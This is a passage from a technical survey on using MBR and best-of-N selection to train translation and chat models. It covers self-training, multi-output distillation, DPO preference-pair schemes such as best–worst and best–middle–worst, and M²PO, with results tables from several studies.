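| Own MBR selection | 30,426 | 58.02 | – |
| Own best-of-N selection | 30,426 | 59.63 | – |
| Human translators | 30,426 | 60.95 | – |
| Own beam search | 200,000 | – | 60.06 |
| Own MBR selection | 200,000 | 59.94 | 61.49 |
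| Own best-of-N selection | 200,000 | 60.49 | 61.11 |
| PaLM-2, greedy decoding | 200,000 | – | 61.61 |
| PaLM-2, best-of-N selection | 200,000 | 62.34 | 62.35 |
| PaLM-2, MBR selection | 200,000 | 63.51 | 63.62 |

Training on the model's own beam search outputs lowered the score, so the gains from self-training came from the selection and not just from more training. But MBR self-training on the smaller set gained only 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant, and the resulting model scored slightly worse than the base model on a newer version of MetricX. With 200,000 sentences, both metrics improved, but the Comet20 score was still a point lower than after training on 30,426 human translations. For a student already trained on those translations, MBR self-training added 0.54 points, which was also not significant.

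The stronger teacher helped much more. Starting from the base model, training on PaLM-2's MBR selections beat training on human translations by 2.56 points. This result still depended on those translations, because Finkelstein and colleagues had fine-tuned PaLM-2 on them. In the last column, training on PaLM-2's greedy outputs raised the score by 0.66 points over human translations alone, and MBR selection added another 2.01. The resulting student scored 63.62 with beam search, slightly above PaLM-2's own greedy outputs (63.23) and close to PaLM-2 with MBR selection (63.76).

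Best-of-N worked better than MBR when the base model generated its own training data, but MBR worked better when PaLM-2 was the teacher. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's samples were too unlike human translations to be useful pseudo-references. The self-trained students in the last column fit this explanation, since their teacher had already improved by learning from human translations and MBR was slightly ahead.

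Another possible reason is metric bias, since BLEURT and Comet20 were trained on the same human ratings. Nine professional translators evaluated some of the systems, but none of the MBR-fine-tuned models. The average error penalty was 1.42 for the base model and 1.18 after training on human translations. Further QE fine-tuning lowered it to 1.10 with the student itself as teacher and 1.09 with PaLM-2 as teacher. Comet20 ranked these systems in the same order, which supports QE fine-tuning but is weaker evidence that Comet20 can be trusted for models trained on BLEURT's choices. The best variant that the translators evaluated scored 62.35, and only metrics support the higher scores of the MBR variants.

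Fine-tuning also changed the effect of selecting again at inference. The student trained on its own MBR selections from the smaller set had a Comet20 score of 58.02. Applying MBR with BLEURT again lowered the score to 55.21, while best-of-N with the MetricX scorer raised it to 60.03. Finkelstein and colleagues interpret the drop as overfitting to a metric that both chooses the training data and selects the final output.

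For the training data, scoring 256 candidates against each other with BLEURT took 7.65 minutes of TPU time per sentence, or about five hours on 5,000 chips for all 200,000 sentences. Best-of-N scoring was 109 times as fast, even on older chips. Fine-tuning on best-of-N output worked as well with 32 candidates as with 256, though the selected translations themselves were better with 256. Finkelstein and colleagues did not test whether the same is true for MBR, where using 32 candidates would cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 64.

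### Training on several top-ranked outputs

Fine-tuning on the winner discards the other 255 candidates, although many of them may be nearly as good. Wang, Briakou and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Throw Away Data*, instead train on the n candidates with the highest expected utility, y₁ to y_n:

loss = −(1/n) × [log P_student(y₁ | x) + … + log P_student(y_n | x)]

With n = 1 this is MBR fine-tuning. A larger n teaches the student to spread its probability over several good translations.

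The teachers and students were PaLM-2 models of different sizes, with 256 candidates per sentence and BLEURT as the utility function. The training data had about 30,000 sentences for English–German and about 1,000 for English–Japanese. The table gives BLEURT scores, multiplied by 100, for students whose teacher was one size larger.

| Training outputs | Smallest student, English–German | Next size up, English–German | Smallest student, English–Japanese |
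|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 65.1 | 76.3 | 51.6 |
| Teacher's beam search | 65.4 | 77.6 | 50.8 |
| MBR winner | 68.1 | 78.4 | 53.4 |
| Top 5 | 69.2 | 78.7 | 55.7 |
| Top 40 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 57.5 |

The smallest student gained the most. The larger one was already close to its teacher's score of 80.1 and stopped improving beyond the top 5 outputs. When Wang and colleagues trained on 5 to 40 random samples instead, the results were about as poor as with beam search, so more outputs were not enough without the ranking.

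Wang and colleagues used BLEURT both to choose the outputs and to score the students, but scores on other metrics were also higher with the larger n. The smallest English–German student scored 19.5 BLEU when trained on beam search outputs, 16.2 when trained on the single winner and 20.9 when trained on the top 40. Its COMET scores were 73.9, 74.3 and 78.4. This may be because a single winner can owe its rank to some peculiarity that BLEURT overrates, which 40 translations are less likely to share. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they had no human evaluation.

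Training on the top 40 outputs for each source sentence took about a third as many source sentences to reach the same quality as training on only the highest-ranked output. The selection step requires no extra computation. Training took longer, with between 1.7 and 7.8 times as many steps as training on beam search outputs.

A stronger teacher sometimes produced a weaker student. Trained on the top 40 outputs, the smallest English–German student reached 70.2 with a teacher that scored 75.5, but 68.6 with one that scored 80.3. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. In a separate test, training first with the weaker teacher and then with a stronger one raised the student's score from 71.3 to 71.8, while the reverse order gave no gain.

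In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from the ranking. They distilled NLLB-200, an open model that covers 200 languages, into students with 65 million parameters for seven translation directions among English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara. For each of 100,000 source sentences, they took up to ten translations from beam search, top-p sampling, top-k sampling or the top of an MBR ranking. Training on several translations per sentence again worked better than training on one. But the MBR translations were best only for the three directions that involved Bambara, where the teacher was weakest. For the other directions, ten sampled translations were generally at least as good for training, even though the individual translations were worse on average.

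They also tested whether the students' gain came from one especially good translation among the ten. They used a reference-free version of COMET to pick the best of ten English–Swahili samples for each source sentence, and trained a student only on those. It was no better than a student trained on a single random sample, so the gain came from variety. The advantage of sampling over beam search shrank with more source sentences and was no longer consistent at one million.

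Two differences may explain why random samples did so much better here than in Wang and colleagues' experiment. First, Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues' student models were not pretrained, so they had to learn their vocabulary from the synthetic translations. Second, the utility function was chrF, which rewards shared wording and so tends to rank similar translations highest. Even MBR's advantage for Bambara is uncertain, because the main evaluation metric was a version of chrF and MBR was not the best method by BLEU.

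### Repeating the process with a model's own selections

*Chasing COMET* (Guttmann, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2024) used only self-training, with COMET as the utility function. To save computation, it took 50 candidates per sentence from beam search instead of a larger number of samples. The average scores therefore measure agreement among highly probable translations, not expected utility under the model's full distribution.

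For Czech–Ukrainian, they had the model translate the Czech side of its training data, about 8 million sentences, and replaced the original Ukrainian translations with the ones MBR selected. They then continued training and repeated the process with the improved model. The table shows the results on a 2022 test set.

| Model | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 87.21 | 74.98 | 58.4 |
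| After round 1 | 88.52 | 76.39 | 60.0 |
| After round 2 | 88.85 | 76.41 | 60.3 |
| After round 3 | 88.96 | 75.78 | 60.1 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. In the third round, COMET kept rising while the other two metrics fell, and BLEURT ended below its level after round 1. Guttmann and colleagues see this as overfitting to COMET. Their rule was to stop when metrics other than COMET got worse, which catches this kind of overfitting but not errors that the metrics share. Finkelstein and colleagues had seen a similar decline one round earlier, when a second round of QE fine-tuning lowered Comet20 from 59.63 to 58.06.

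Self-training also helped a model that already specialised in English–German biomedical texts. Its COMET score on medical sentences rose from 86.82 to 87.28 with 2 million biomedical prompts, and to 87.20 with 2 million general ones. The prompts' subject hardly mattered, so the model probably learned less about medical vocabulary than about general habits that COMET rewards. A second round of self-training brought no further gain.

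For English–Hausa, selecting the training data with COMET raised the score on AfriCOMET, a metric designed for African languages, from 69.8 to 72.1. Selecting it with AfriCOMET itself raised the score to 72.4. The general metric was therefore nearly as useful as the specialised one, as far as automatic scores can show.

### Use in translation systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems have used best-of-N selection to build larger training sets. Google had already released a dataset of English–German translations by PaLM-2, chosen by MBR and best-of-N selection. *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset* (2024) found that this data worked better for training than traditional web-crawled data.

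In January 2026 Google presented TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the developers started with a million source texts per language pair. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, translated each text once with greedy decoding and once by sampling. The developers kept up to 10,000 texts for which the sample beat the greedy output by the largest margin on a reference-free version of MetricX, since selection seemed most likely to help on those texts. Gemini then produced 128 translations of each remaining text, and the developers kept the one that the same metric scored highest. Filtering the texts first saves computation, but it may favour texts that the metric scores wrongly.

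The developers fine-tuned Gemma 3 on these translations, along with human translations and general instructions, and then used reinforcement learning with several rewards, including the same MetricX scorer. MetricX scores improved for all 55 language pairs tested. Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter model with the original Gemma 3 on ten pairs and found clearly fewer errors for seven. Results were about the same for the two pairs with German as the target language, and Japanese–English got worse, with the average penalty rising from 11.6 to 13.4 because of mistranslated names. Names were also a weakness of COMET when Amrhein and Sennrich used it for selection. The evaluation covers the whole training process, so we can't tell from it how much the selected translations helped or whether they caused the errors with names.

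Other teams have added training on preference pairs. For the 2025 translation competition, the Polish company Laniqo, where the *Chasing COMET* experiments took place, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on synthetic data with contrastive preference optimization, a method related to DPO (Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues, 2025, *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task*). The company still used quality metrics to choose the final translations. *NTTSU at WMT2025 General Translation Task* (Yin, Deguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also combined fine-tuning and preference training with MBR selection when translating, and used the surrounding text to keep whole documents consistent. A public translation service has more reason than a competition system to rely on the trained model alone, because selecting among candidates takes extra computation.

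## Preference pairs from the best, middle and worst candidates

Fine-tuning on selected outputs uses only the top of the MBR ranking, while preference training can also use the candidates below it. Which candidates to pair is an open question, since 32 candidates form 496 possible pairs.

### The DPO loss

DPO has the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the model that does this best for a reward R is

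P(y | x) = P_start(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here P_start is the model before preference training, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Most papers call P_start the reference model, which is unrelated to reference texts.) The parameter β controls how far a reward can move the model from P_start, and a higher β keeps it closer. If one output's reward is 1 point higher than another's, a β of 0.7 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 4, and a β of 0.1 multiplies it by about 22,000.

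The formula also works in reverse, so any model implies a reward for each output. Z(x) is the same for both outputs in a pair and drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the difference is the *margin*:

m = β × [ log( P(y_w | x) / P_start(y_w | x) ) − log( P(y_l | x) / P_start(y_l | x) ) ]

The DPO loss for the pair is then

loss = −log σ(m), with σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

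The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives σ(m) as the predicted chance that a judge prefers y_w. Before training, the margin m is 0, so this chance is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69.

The loss depends on which output ranked higher but not by how much, so a pair with utilities of 0.70 and 0.69 counts as much as a pair with 0.70 and 0.30. When people label pairs, they often disagree about close ones, which keeps the best-fitting margin finite. MBR labels each pair once, by expected utility, so there is no such disagreement and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. β then slows the model's drift but doesn't set a firm limit, so the drift also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

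### Four ways to pair the candidates

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) were the first to train a model with DPO on its own MBR rankings, in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They compared four schemes for choosing preference pairs. In the table, candidate 1 has the highest expected utility and candidate 8 the lowest, and each pair lists the preferred candidate first.

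| Scheme | Pairs from eight candidates | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best–worst (BW) | (1, 8) | 1 |
| Best–middle–worst (BMW) | (1, 4), (4, 8) | 2 |
| Consecutive pairs | (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (5, 6), (6, 7), (7, 8) | 7 |
| Consecutive pairs with a stride of 2 | (1, 3), (3, 5), (5, 7) | 3 |

In the BMW scheme, the middle candidate is the rejected output when paired with the best candidate and the preferred output when paired with the worst. The stride is meant to keep the model from learning distinctions between translations that are close in rank. With an even number of candidates, a stride of 2 also leaves out the worst one.

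### Results in translation

Yang and colleagues used BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. For each source sentence they sampled 8, 16 or 32 translations at a temperature of 0.7, used them as both candidates and pseudo-references, and ranked them with BLEURT. They trained on source texts only, although every prompt included the same two example translations. After one pass over the data, the model translated with ordinary beam search. Its BLEURT score for Chinese–English news was 59.6 before training, and the table shows the scores afterwards.

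| Scheme | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BW | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| BMW | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Consecutive pairs | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Consecutive pairs with a stride | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

BW and BMW scored within 0.6 points of each other, and BW scored higher with 32 candidates. Consecutive pairs did worse, especially with 32 candidates, which gave 31 pairs per sentence. For the last row, Yang and colleagues set the stride to a quarter of the number of candidates (2, 4 and 8 for 8, 16 and 32 candidates). This helped with 16 and 32 candidates but not with 8.

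The starting score is uncertain. Yang and colleagues label this comparison as BLOOMZ, but their main results give 62.3 for BLOOMZ trained on BMW pairs from eight candidates. The 63.9 in the table matches BLOOMZ-mt, a related model that had extra training in translation and started at 60.3. If the comparison used BLOOMZ-mt, every gain is 0.7 points smaller and consecutive pairs from 32 candidates gained almost nothing, but the order of the schemes stays the same.

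The next table compares the trained model with MBR selection. The results are for BLOOMZ, averaged over six test sets that cover translation to and from English for Chinese and French. The model was trained on BMW pairs, with 8 candidates per sentence for Chinese and 16 for French.

| Method | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search before training | 62.8 | 79.3 | 25.0 |
| MBR selection among 8 | 65.2 | 80.3 | 21.6 |
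| MBR selection among 32 | 67.3 | 81.1 | 22.8 |
| Beam search after training | 67.0 | 81.9 | 27.1 |

The trained model came close to MBR selection among 32 candidates on BLEURT and beat it on COMET. Training on MBR rankings also raised BLEU, even though MBR selection itself lowered it. The difference may arise because MBR selection has to return a raw sample, including any odd words, while the trained model could use beam search. Yang and colleagues also found that the margins on sentences outside the training data grew steadily during training, so the model had learned something more general than the rankings it was shown.

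### When training went wrong

The results depended heavily on β. The table shows Chinese–English scores for BLOOMZ-mt, trained on stride pairs from eight candidates.

| β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

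At β = 0.1, BLEURT rose by 4.2 points while BLEU fell from 16.4 to 9.9, and the model tended to repeat itself. BLEURT had ranked the training candidates, so metric bias carried over into training. Anyone who tuned β on BLEURT alone would have chosen 0.3, which lowers both other metrics. Yang and colleagues used 0.7 for their main experiments.

Training also damaged a version of BLOOMZ-mt that had first been trained on 20,000 human translations between French and English. After DPO on BW pairs, its French–English BLEU score fell from 44.2 to 27.3 and its COMET score from 86.6 to 83.4, while BLEURT fell only from 76.9 to 76.4. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in BLEU to the model writing too much (over-generation). They also note that MBR selection had not consistently improved this model on the French test sets, so its rankings were a weak training signal. But the weak signal can't be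 the whole explanation, because selection among 32 candidates had raised French–English BLEURT by 1.3 points and COMET by 0.3.

No human evaluated any of these translations. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier work in which professional translators found fewer errors in translations selected with BLEURT than in beam search output. That work tested selection from a fixed model, so its results don't cover faults that training introduces, such as repetition and over-generation.

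### BW and BMW on other tasks

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison for chat answers, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with the Prometheus judge as the utility function. In each of three training rounds, they sampled 12 new candidates per prompt from the latest model and made five passes over the resulting pairs, with β set to 0.1.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, BW | AlpacaEval 2.0, BMW | MT-Bench, BW | MT-Bench, BMW |
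|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.18 | 5.18 | 5.43 | 5.43 |
| Round 1 | 5.68 | 4.95 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| Round 2 | 7.22 | 8.06 | 6.11 | 5.96 |
| Round 3 | 8.86 | 8.88 | 6.14 | 5.97 |

After three rounds, BW and BMW were level on AlpacaEval, and BW was slightly ahead on MT-Bench. BMW had been behind on AlpacaEval after the first round and ahead after the second, so stopping after either round would have given a misleading comparison. The BMW runs used twice as many pairs with the same number of passes, but the extra training produced no measurable improvement.

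Khnaisser's (2024) Cambridge master's thesis, *Direct Preference Optimisation for Natural Language Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, is more favourable to BMW. Khnaisser tested summarisation, question answering and question generation with two 7-billion-parameter models, using BERTScore both to rank 32 candidates per prompt and to evaluate the results. The table gives each scheme's score at its best β.

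| Task | Beam search before training | BW | BMW | Stride of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 85.6 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| Question answering | 86.0 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| Question generation | 87.9 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 88.6 |

BMW scored highest on all three tasks, but by no more than 0.3 points, and partly because of the choice of β. In question answering, it scored highest only at a β of 0.01, while BW scored higher than BMW at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. BMW was more robust in question generation, where the BW model hallucinated at a β of 0.1 but the BMW model was usable. Stride pairs scored lowest on all three tasks, and in summarisation they left the model slightly worse than before.

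Khnaisser also tracked output probabilities during BW training and found that the preferred outputs became less probable. The margin still grew because the rejected outputs lost probability faster. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the margin. The lost probability must go to texts outside the pair.

### Why BW and BMW start alike

A short calculation helps to explain why the two schemes give such similar results. Let g(y) be the change in the model's weights that raises the log probability of y fastest. For one pair, DPO moves the weights in the direction

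β × σ(−m) × [ g(y_w) − g(y_l) ]

The factor β × σ(−m) is the pair's weight. It is large when the model ranks the two outputs wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. At the start of training the model equals its starting point, so m = 0 and σ(0) = 1/2 for every pair, whatever the outputs are. Writing B, M and W for the best, middle and worst candidates, the BW scheme gives

(β/2) × [ g(B) − g(W) ]

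and the two BMW pairs together give

(β/2) × [ g(B) − g(M) ] + (β/2) × [ g(M) − g(W) ] = (β/2) × [ g(B) − g(W) ]

At first, the model learns nothing from the BMW scheme that it wouldn't learn from BW, because one pair pushes the middle candidate's probability down exactly as hard as the other pushes it up. The same happens with consecutive pairs, where the pushes on candidates 2 to 7 cancel and only those on the best and the worst remain.

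The equality is exact only for the sum over all of a prompt's pairs, before any weights have changed. Training splits the pairs into small batches, and the weights have already changed a little by the time the middle candidate appears again. The optimiser in these experiments, RMSProp, also rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so the total change in the weights need not match.

The schemes separate as the margins grow. The BW margin is always the sum of the two BMW margins, because the middle candidate's implied reward drops out. Suppose the margin is 1 between best and middle and 2 between middle and worst, which makes it 3 between best and worst. The pushes on the three candidates are then:

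| Candidate | BW | BMW |
|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.05β | +0.27β |
| Middle | 0 | −0.15β |
| Worst | −0.05β | −0.12β |

BW now barely updates the model on this prompt, while BMW still does. BMW also pushes the middle candidate down, because the model separates it from the worst candidate better than from the best. In Khnaisser's measurements, the margin between middle and worst is larger than the margin between best and middle on all three tasks. If the two margins were equal, the upward and downward pushes on the middle candidate would still cancel.

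Training on consecutive pairs keeps pushing the candidates apart for even longer. If a total margin of 3 is spread evenly over seven pairs, each margin is only 0.43, and the push on the best candidate is 0.39β, about eight times the BW figure. This resembles training with a lower β, but that can't be the main reason for the poor scores, because a lower β mostly raised BLEURT in Yang and colleagues' experiments, whereas consecutive pairs had lower BLEURT scores than BW.

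### Errors in the ranking of close candidates

A more likely reason is that many consecutive pairs are in the wrong order, because neighbours in the ranking may differ in utility by less than the error in the estimates.

Suppose eight candidates have true expected utilities spaced 0.02 apart, so the best and worst differ by 0.14. Suppose also that the estimated difference between any two candidates has a standard error of 0.05, as it would after averaging over eight pseudo-references if the difference in utility had a standard deviation of 0.14 across pseudo-references. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of ordering a pair wrongly is as follows.

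| Scheme | True gap | Chance of a wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BW | 0.14 | 0.3% |
| BMW, middle over worst | 0.08 | 5% |
| BMW, best over middle | 0.06 | 12% |
| Stride of 2 | 0.04 | 21% |
| Consecutive pairs | 0.02 | 34% |

Wrong labels partly cancel the right ones. If 34 percent of the labels are wrong, the average initial push towards the better candidate is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 times what it would be with perfect labels, compared with 0.994 times if 0.3 percent are wrong.

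This calculation assumes that the pseudo-references are independent draws and that the pair was chosen before scoring. Neither assumption fully holds, because the candidates usually serve as each other's pseudo-references and the schemes pick pairs using the same noisy scores. As a result, the candidate that appears best is often one whose score is too high by chance. Errors are also correlated across consecutive pairs, which share candidates. For example, an overrated middle candidate affects both BMW pairs.

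With more candidates, more consecutive pairs end up in the wrong order. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the rate that Ichihara and colleagues proved for MBR selection, so going from 8 to 32 pseudo-references halves it to 0.025. But if the 32 candidates cover the same range of 0.14, neighbours are 0.0045 apart, and 43 percent of consecutive pairs would be in the wrong order. This is consistent with the drop from 62.5 to 60.4 in Yang and colleagues' results. The calculation also predicts that with eight candidates a stride of 2 should beat consecutive pairs, but in the experiment the stride of 2 scored 0.2 points lower.

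### How far apart the two outputs should be

Many developers pair the best candidate with the worst, which seems the obvious choice if wide gaps are safer. For LLM-jp-4, a 2026 language model, the developers sampled four responses per prompt, had a larger model score each one without a reference, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). The judge gave whole-number scores, so ties were common enough to need a rule. The developers drew one preferred response at random from those tied at the top and up to two rejected ones from those tied at the bottom.

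With large pools, however, the worst candidate can be too bad to be useful. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 200 responses per prompt from four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and scored them with a reward model. As the pool grew, models trained on the best and worst responses did not keep improving, and Llama 3 8B Instruct got worse. The researchers then took seven points in each prompt's distribution of rewards: the minimum, the maximum, the mean (μ), and the points one and two standard deviations (σ) above and below the mean. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings of these points.

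The rejected response that worked best was usually the one at μ − 2σ, not the minimum. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 48.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 when trained on responses at μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ, about 3 points more than with best–worst pairs. Pairs that were too close did far worse, and the score was 34.6 percent when μ + 2σ was preferred and μ + σ rejected. Best–worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the six pairings whose losses Xiao and colleagues tracked, which suggests that they were too easy and the model overfitted.

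This warning matters less for MBR because comparing candidates pairwise keeps pools small, so the worst candidate is rarely extreme. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of 200 responses lies on average 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.1 for the worst of 32 and 1.4 for the worst of 8. For larger pools, Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all the responses with the worst of five chosen at random. MBR selection could use the same rule without extra scoring.

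Their results are also relevant to the second BMW pair, where the preferred output is a middling one. With the rejected response fixed at μ − 2σ, the trained models improved as the preferred response's score rose from the middle. *AIR* (2025) held the distribution of score gaps constant and found that training on pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 beat training on pairs where it scored 6 or less, by an average of 9.35 points across several benchmarks. A pair with scores of 9 and 7 is therefore better than one with scores of 3 and 1. Such a cut-off is hard to apply to expected utility, which tends to be low for open-ended requests as well as for poor responses.

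*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which deals with reasoning strategies, argues that pairs without the best option use up training on ranking inferior ones. Its first training stage therefore pairs the best strategy with every alternative. For eight MBR candidates, this would give the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and so on to (1, 8). No candidate would be preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so no opposing pushes would cancel, and at the start of training the best candidate would get seven times the push it gets from one BW pair. But this would also bring back the noisy comparison between the top two candidates.

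Other work selects pairs using more than the gap in external scores. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure that is higher when the reward gap is large relative to the difference between the two texts, since many irrelevant differences make it hard for the model to learn what made one text better. Datasets with higher values of this measure tended to train better models. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), choosing pairs by DPO's implicit reward gap worked better than choosing them by the gap in external scores. The method favours pairs with a small implicit gap, to which the DPO loss gives the most weight.

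Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, treat choosing pairs as an experimental design problem. They generate a large pool of outputs and calculate which comparisons would be most informative for DPO, given a limited number of human labels. In their experiments, this method needed fewer labels than the usual rules of thumb. With MBR, the scores already determine the labels, so the scarce resources are training time and reliable labels.

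A utility function that finds good winners may still make poor pairs, because the pairs also depend on the bottom of the ranking. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) reports a test of several ranking rules, using the same model and 4,000 pairs for each. Training on pairs from the most successful rule gave a score of 0.758 on a measure based on 16 attempts per problem. Another rule had looked best on validation data for picking a single answer, but training on its pairs gave only 0.571. Most research on MBR utility functions has examined how good the winner is. Much less has examined whether the lowest-ranked candidate is bad or merely unusual, like Canberra in the earlier example.

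### Using the whole ranking with M²PO

The strongest recent case for using more than one pair comes from *M2PO*, a translation paper in which Wang, Xu and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) argue that best–worst pairs miss a common kind of error. They compared two reference-free scorers against a measure of *coverage*, the share of the source's meaning that survives in the translation. The scorers were reliable for very good and very bad translations, but in between they often gave high scores to fluent translations that omitted or added content. Such translations tend to fall in the middle of a ranking, where the BW scheme never uses them.

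M²PO scores candidates without MBR. It multiplies a reference-free score by a faithfulness factor that a language model assigns, from 1.0 for a full match with the source down to 0.1 for none. It then combines the result with the candidate's average log probability under the model being trained, which gets more weight as training proceeds. With eight candidates, it pairs the best with the worst and works inward to form four pairs: (1, 8), (2, 7), (3, 6) and (4, 5). Each pair's weight is its score gap divided by the sum of all four gaps. If the scores were evenly spaced, the weights would be 0.44, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.06.

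This avoids both problems described above. Each candidate appears in only one pair, so no candidate is pushed both up and down. The loss pushes the probabilities of the top four up and those of the bottom four down. The closest pair, which is the most likely to be in the wrong order, has very little weight. The pairwise loss comes from contrastive preference optimization, which drops the starting model from the formula and adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred output. This added term works against the fall in the preferred output's probability that Khnaisser observed with DPO. A further loss term rewards the model for ranking all eight candidates correctly.

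Wang and colleagues trained GemmaX2-28-9B, an open translation model with 9 billion parameters, on about 20,000 source texts. Half of the candidates came from the model itself and half from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows averages over six translation directions.

| Training | Coverage | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| M²PO with a single pair | 97.42 | 89.16 |
| M²PO without the faithfulness factor | 96.99 | 89.28 |
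| M²PO without the ranking loss | 97.15 | 89.19 |
| Full M²PO | 97.87 | 89.67 |

A single pair achieved about three-quarters of the gain in coverage and four-fifths of the gain in XCOMET. The additional pairs helped, but the faithfulness factor contributed about twice as much to coverage. Better scoring may therefore help more than additional pairs. In another experiment, all the candidates came from the model itself, which is closer to the MBR setting. There, M²PO without the faithfulness factor beat ordinary single-pair training by only 0.1 points on coverage and 0.3 on XCOMET.

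Unlike Yang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues had people check the results. In a blind evaluation of 450 translations from English into Chinese, German and Japanese, experts rated the original model 3.53 out of 5, GPT-4o-mini 4.33 and the M²PO model 4.37. Training raised the share of fully faithful translations from 73 to 89 percent. The experts did not rate a model trained on single pairs, so only automatic metrics support using several pairs.

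## Repeated self-training of instruction-following models

A round of DPO changes a model's answers, so the old preference pairs reflect its remaining weaknesses poorly. One remedy is to sample new candidates from the trained model, rank them and train again. Wu and colleagues did this in the chat experiment from the previous section, and all their results below are for BW pairs.

### The training loop

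They started from the base versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which can continue a text but have not learned to follow instructions. Using the chat versions would have brought in biases from Meta's own training. The procedure was as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model on 3,000 examples from UltraChat, a set of conversations generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using only the first question and answer of each.
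2. Take 3,000 new UltraChat prompts and sample 12 candidates for each from the latest model.
3. Rank the candidates by expected utility, with the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 as the judge, and train the model with DPO on the best and the worst for each prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, with 3,000 new prompts each time.

The training needs no human labelling, but it does rely on two other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers for step 1, and the judge is a separate model that stays the same throughout.

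The three rounds take 1,296,000 judge scores. MBR selection among 30 candidates takes 900 scores per request, so 1,440 requests would take as many scores as the three rounds. These counts exclude the computation for sampling and DPO training.

### Results after three rounds

The table shows scores on the same two benchmarks as in the selection experiments. All the models used greedy decoding except in the second row, where MBR selected among 30 candidates. The MT-Bench scores cover only the first turn of each conversation because the models had trained on single questions.

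| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Starting model with MBR selection | 9.99 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Fine-tuned on 12,000 UltraChat answers | 6.35 | 9.40 | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| Best-of-N pairs, round 1 | 5.78 | 10.3 | 5.78 | 6.08 |
| Best-of-N pairs, round 2 | 6.22 | 11.2 | 5.91 | 6.41 |
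| Best-of-N pairs, round 3 | 6.40 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| MBR pairs, round 1 | 5.68 | 10.8 | 5.78 | 6.48 |
| MBR pairs, round 2 | 7.22 | 13.9 | 6.11 | 6.73 |
| MBR pairs, round 3 | 8.86 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |

On AlpacaEval, the 13-billion-parameter model exceeded its MBR selection score in the second round, while the 7-billion-parameter model closed only about three-quarters of the gap to its own. On MT-Bench, both models ended above their MBR scores. When Wu and colleagues used the starting model's greedy answers as the AlpacaEval baseline instead of GPT-4's, the trained models did about as well as MBR selection.

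MBR pairs worked better than best-of-N pairs from the same judge, though they took more compute to make. For the smaller model, the advantage was not visible after one round, when the two methods were level on MT-Bench and best-of-N was 0.1 points ahead on AlpacaEval. After three rounds, MBR was ahead by 2.46 points on AlpacaEval.

These models are still weak. Meta's chat versions of the same two models scored 14.4 and 19.0 on AlpacaEval with greedy decoding in the selection experiments, well above the 8.86 and 15.3 here. The loop improved models that had only brief fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would improve a model that has already had extensive preference training.

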